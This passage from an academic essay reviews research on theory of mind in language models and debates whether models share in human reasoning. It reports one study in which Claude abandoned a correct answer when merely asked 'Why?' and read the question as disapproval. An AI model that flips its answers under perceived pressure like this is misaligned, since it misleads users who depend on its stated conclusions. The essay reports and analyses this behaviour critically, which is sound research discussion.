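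Later models cope with most changes of this kind. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, wrote altered stories that no model could have seen in training. Four models that reason before answering, including GPT-5 and a version of Claude, solved most of them but did badly on two types. In one story, Adu leaves a flower on a chest, and while he is at school Lin moves it to a suitcase. Claude called this a "classic false belief task" and predicted that Adu would look on the chest. This is apparently wrong because a flower on a suitcase is in plain view. De Haan and colleagues think models fail here because they cannot picture the scene. Claude's words would be explained equally well if it had recognised a familiar story and missed the change.

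Harder questions put one belief inside another, such as "Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is?" You, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Belief Nesting*, point out that these can be easier than they look. If all four people watched the cake's last move together, the answer is simply where the cake is. You and colleagues therefore take the chain one step at a time (what Amy thinks, what Amy thinks Ben thinks, and so on) and find the latest event that settles each step:

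effective order = number of different events that settle the steps

In an older test, only 3 of 120 questions with four layers of belief had an effective order of four. You et al. wrote stories in which a different event settles each layer, and asked four models to answer without reasoning first. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Layers of belief | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
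| GPT-6 Sol | 92.0 | 62.0 | 58.5 | 32.5 | 36.0 |
| Average of four models | 73.5 | 44.6 | 43.6 | 20.0 | 21.9 |

When the models could reason before answering, their average score on four-layer questions rose to 60.5 per cent. In a small pilot study, people got only 6.7 per cent of these questions right, although they could not reread the stories. Failure at this depth is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks something people have, and most explanations of behaviour need only one or two layers.

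A model also has to apply information about someone's beliefs when predicting their behaviour. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* describes a story in which Mary picks up a tin of crisps without knowing they are mouldy. Models correctly answered that she did not know about the mould, but often predicted that she would report it. An explainer that made this mistake would describe the subject's beliefs correctly and still get the behaviour wrong.

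Tests that require action address this weakness. Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, asked models to give simulated characters particular beliefs by moving objects and sending people in and out of rooms. To make someone believe that a clock is still in the cupboard, for example, a model could send them out before moving it. GPT-5 succeeded in about 80 per cent of tasks and was the only one of six models to beat the human participants. But its success varied more than theirs when the same task was set in different places, such as a hotel or a hospital, which should have made no difference.

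In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had people and language models play games against a computer. In one game, an employee decides whether to work or shirk while an employer decides whether to inspect, and the employer adapts to what the employee seems to expect. People playing the employee earned an average of 0.545 points per round, and GPT-5 earned 0.533. GPT-4.1 shirked nearly every time and earned 0.371. When the researchers had it predict the employer's move before each choice, its earnings rose to 0.556, so it could anticipate an opponent but did not do so unprompted. In rock-paper-scissors, GPT-5 beat the human average, and its results improved against more sophisticated opponents while people's got worse.

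In the inspection game, the same model of play best fitted both GPT-5 and the human participants. In this model, players consider how their own moves influence the opponent. The shared fit is limited evidence of a common process, because simulations from the model reproduced GPT-5's earnings but not how often it changed its move.

Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, studied the internal process in two smaller models. They swapped the output of individual attention heads (components that pass information between parts of a text) between matched stories and measured how the answers changed. One group of heads signalled that a character's belief no longer matched the world, and a later group retrieved the answer. The first group did the same for outdated photographs and for copied lists in computer code.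 When Sahin and colleagues added the signal from photograph stories to belief stories, it shifted the answers about as much as the signal from belief stories did.

In people, one brain region responds more to false beliefs than to out-of-date photographs, though researchers debate how specialised it is. The two language models may have no equivalent, since they seem to track Sally's belief much as they track the contents of an old photograph, which is enough to predict where she will look. Sahin and colleagues leave open whether the models also have a mechanism specific to beliefs.

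### What a model may inherit

A language model has almost certainly learned that a queue is a reason for a detour, because people often mention queues when they write about their journeys home. Gweon, Fan and Kim (2023), in *Socially intelligent machines that learn from humans and help humans learn*, point out that people wrote most of the text used to train these models for other people, often with a particular reader in mind. The training procedure does not explicitly account for the writers' intentions, but the text still contains traces of them.

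Bundy, Chater and Muggleton (2023), in *Introduction to 'Cognitive artificial intelligence'*, summarise two opposing views of how much a model can gain from training on human language. Ellie Pavlick argues that a whole language community, rather than each individual speaker, connects words to the world. Most people who use the word "uranium", for example, have never handled any. A model trained on the community's language might therefore inherit the connection too. Nick Chater thinks that people communicate by "virtual bargaining", in which each asks what *we* should think or do and works out what both would agree on if they could discuss it. In his view, language is the product of generations of such bargaining, so a model trained on it may learn the results without going through the bargaining itself.

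These views are compatible if Pavlick is right about what words mean and Chater is right about how people settle new cases. In that case, a model could know that queues are a good reason for a detour and still be poor at working out with someone whether a headache from brake lights is also a good reason.

Gweon and colleagues are more cautious than Pavlick, and say that machines do not come equipped with human concepts. This is clearly true of AlphaGo, the Go program whose 37th move in a 2016 game confused even expert players, but less clearly true of a model trained on human writing. Gweon and colleagues accept that such models might learn representations that correspond to beliefs, desires and goals.

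Measuring whether a model has human standards is difficult because people's standards differ. For *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2026) gave 117 people questions from nine tests of social and moral judgment, including two on inferring mental states. On average, participants agreed with the official answers only 69.7 per cent of the time. One test labelled the remark "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" unsupportive, but participants rated its supportiveness at 69 out of 100 on average. A model with a perfect score on that test would have contradicted most of them about this remark. Ying and colleagues recommend comparing models with the whole spread of human answers, including how unsure people are.

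A model can also apply a human standard to the wrong question. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts* (2026) discusses a finding by Suzgun and colleagues that language models often fail to acknowledge a false belief that a user has just stated. According to the paper, much depends on how the question is phrased. Correcting a falsehood is usually helpful, but an investigator who asks what the commuter believed needs to hear that she thought there was a queue, whether or not there was one.

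### Answering challenges

Two people discussing a detour can notice that they mean different things by "the bridge" and correct the misunderstanding. This requires each to have some idea of what the other knows. Gweon and colleagues describe how early this ability develops. Children had to show a learner a toy on which only three of 20 buttons played music. If the learner knew nothing about the toy, the children pressed all 20 buttons, since pressing only the three that worked might suggest that the rest did too. If the learner already knew that few buttons worked, the children pressed just those three.

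Language models can adapt an explanation to a seven-year-old when asked, but this does not show that they would notice a misunderstanding nobody had pointed out. Slater and colleagues observe that most tests of how models reason about minds consist of passive questions and answers, so a model can score well without having to find out what its listener has understood.

De Haan and colleagues report an exchange that shows how hard it is to interpret a model's response to a challenge. In the scenario, Jake puts toys in a box, closes it and labels it "nike shoes" himself. With its reasoning switched off, Claude answered that Jake would believe the box contained shoes, because the label would override his memory. The researchers asked only "Why?" Claude replied that they were right to question its answer, then changed it and correctly explained that Jake had packed the box and written the label.

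Claude gave good reasons for the change. But the question contained no objection, and Claude treated it as a sign of disapproval. A model that abandons its answer whenever someone seems doubtful will correct many mistakes but also give up many correct answers. De Haan and colleagues gave such reversals a partial mark, which is generous unless the model also keeps its correct answers when someone asks "Why?"

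A fair test would present a model with sound and unsound objections, expressed equally firmly:

responsiveness to reasons = share of answers revised after sound objections − share revised after unsound ones

Suppose a model attributes the commuter's detour to a queue. "The traffic records show that the bridge was clear all evening" is a sound objection. "I have studied traffic for 20 years and I don't believe it" gives the model much less reason to revise its explanation. A model that revised its explanation 90 per cent of the time after each objection would score zero, as would one that never revised it.

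The hint tests suggest that pressure has some effect, though trusting a professor can be reasonable, and people do it too. When chemists discussed drug molecules with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, nobody checked whether the model's revisions were improvements.

### What would count as taking part

People who agree on all these results may still disagree about whether a language model shares in human reasoning. On the functional view, it does if it performs reliably. De Haan and colleagues explicitly adopt this view, following Alan Turing, and treat acting as if one had a skill as equivalent to having it. They can still discount a high score if a small change to a story makes the model fail, because that failure is also part of its performance.

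The obvious difficulty for the functional view is that simple devices can perform well on narrow tests. An ordinary program written by You and colleagues looks up who saw what and who knew that they saw it. It correctly answered all 90 of the questions for which they supplied correct records, yet it would be odd to say that the program had taken Amy's point of view. A functionalist can reply that the program cannot read a story, play a game or explain a detour, and that anything that could reliably do all of these would have the ability in every sense that matters to an investigator.

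On the constitutive view, taking part is a relation between participants, which skill alone does not guarantee. *The Parasitic Nature of Social AI* (Sætra, 2020) draws on the philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer, for whom understanding means coming to an understanding *with someone* and is closely connected with agreement. Both parties normally change as they reach common ground. If machines understand nothing, Sætra argues, only the human changes. He imagines a robot that acts as if it has lost something. A child might conclude that the robot wants the object back and try to help, although the robot wants nothing. Sætra calls this false shared intentionality, because the child is trying to share a mind with something that has none.

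Sætra was writing about social robots before today's language models existed. His claim that only the human changes does not describe the chemists' sessions, in which the model often revised its answers. Revising an answer does not by itself show agreement, however. Sætra endorses the idea that a genuine partner does not simply bend to our wishes and has to be engaged with on terms that emerge from the dialogue. A model that gives way to any objection would fail this condition. Sætra excludes machines only in so far as they lack the capacity for dialogue and for a "meeting of subjectivities". Researchers can test the capacity for dialogue, but there is no agreed test for a meeting of subjectivities.

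Another version of the constitutive view, in the spirit of Habermas, requires accountability. A psychologist who publishes a careless explanation can lose colleagues' trust, whereas a model can defend its explanation flawlessly with nothing at stake. This difference affects who should take responsibility for a published claim more than it affects whether the claim is true or whether an investigator can understand it.

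Gweon and colleagues take a position between the two views. They think good output is not enough and want teachers and learners to reason about each other's minds, but they do not require machines to copy human social learning in full. They note that human communication is imperfect and may not always be the best model. They add that people need to learn how machines think, and may even need new concepts, as children do when they first learn what "three" means.

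Sætra argues that people can know they are dealing with a machine and still respond to it socially, which he calls partial deception. This is a practical warning for investigators, whether or not current language models reason as humans do. An investigator who feels that a chatbot has understood the question may accept its explanation too readily, because that feeling reflects human social instincts and does not show what the chatbot has understood.

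### The inheritance problem

Suppose a language model explains someone's behaviour well. It is tempting to argue as follows:

1. The model produced a good explanation.
2. The model takes no part in human reasoning.
3. So producing a good explanation does not require taking part in human reasoning.

The argument is valid, but the second claim is doubtful for current language models. They can often keep track of what people believe, and they are familiar, at least second-hand, with what people count as a reason. Even if a model had no such abilities, its explanation might have come from people who do. A tourist who orders dinner from a phrase book has not shown that communication is possible without knowledge of the language, since whoever wrote the phrase book knew it. Likewise, AutoCog's idea of diminishing returns probably came from psychologists, who had developed it by thinking about people.

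Logic learners provide a cleaner test, because researchers can list everything people have given them. The exhaustive search through edited puzzle programs was similar, although it started from programs people had written. Comparing such a search with one guided by a language model can suggest how much the model's inheritance from people contributes, provided that both searches are allowed to make the same kinds of edit.

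If a language model explains someone's behaviour badly, that also does not show that it needed shared reasoning. It might have lost track of who saw what, as models did with deeply nested beliefs, or lacked information that any human explainer would have needed too.

Sahin and colleagues' method suggests a more direct experiment. Researchers could suppress the signal that a belief no longer matches the world and ask the model to explain people's behaviour. If its explanations of mistaken actions got worse while its other explanations stayed the same, the model had been relying on its ability to track beliefs. Suppressing the signal might also damage many other abilities, because the same attention heads handle photographs and computer code. If the explanations were as good as before, the model might still have been repeating what people had written about similar cases. To rule that out, the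 researchers would have to test it on behaviour that nobody had yet explained.
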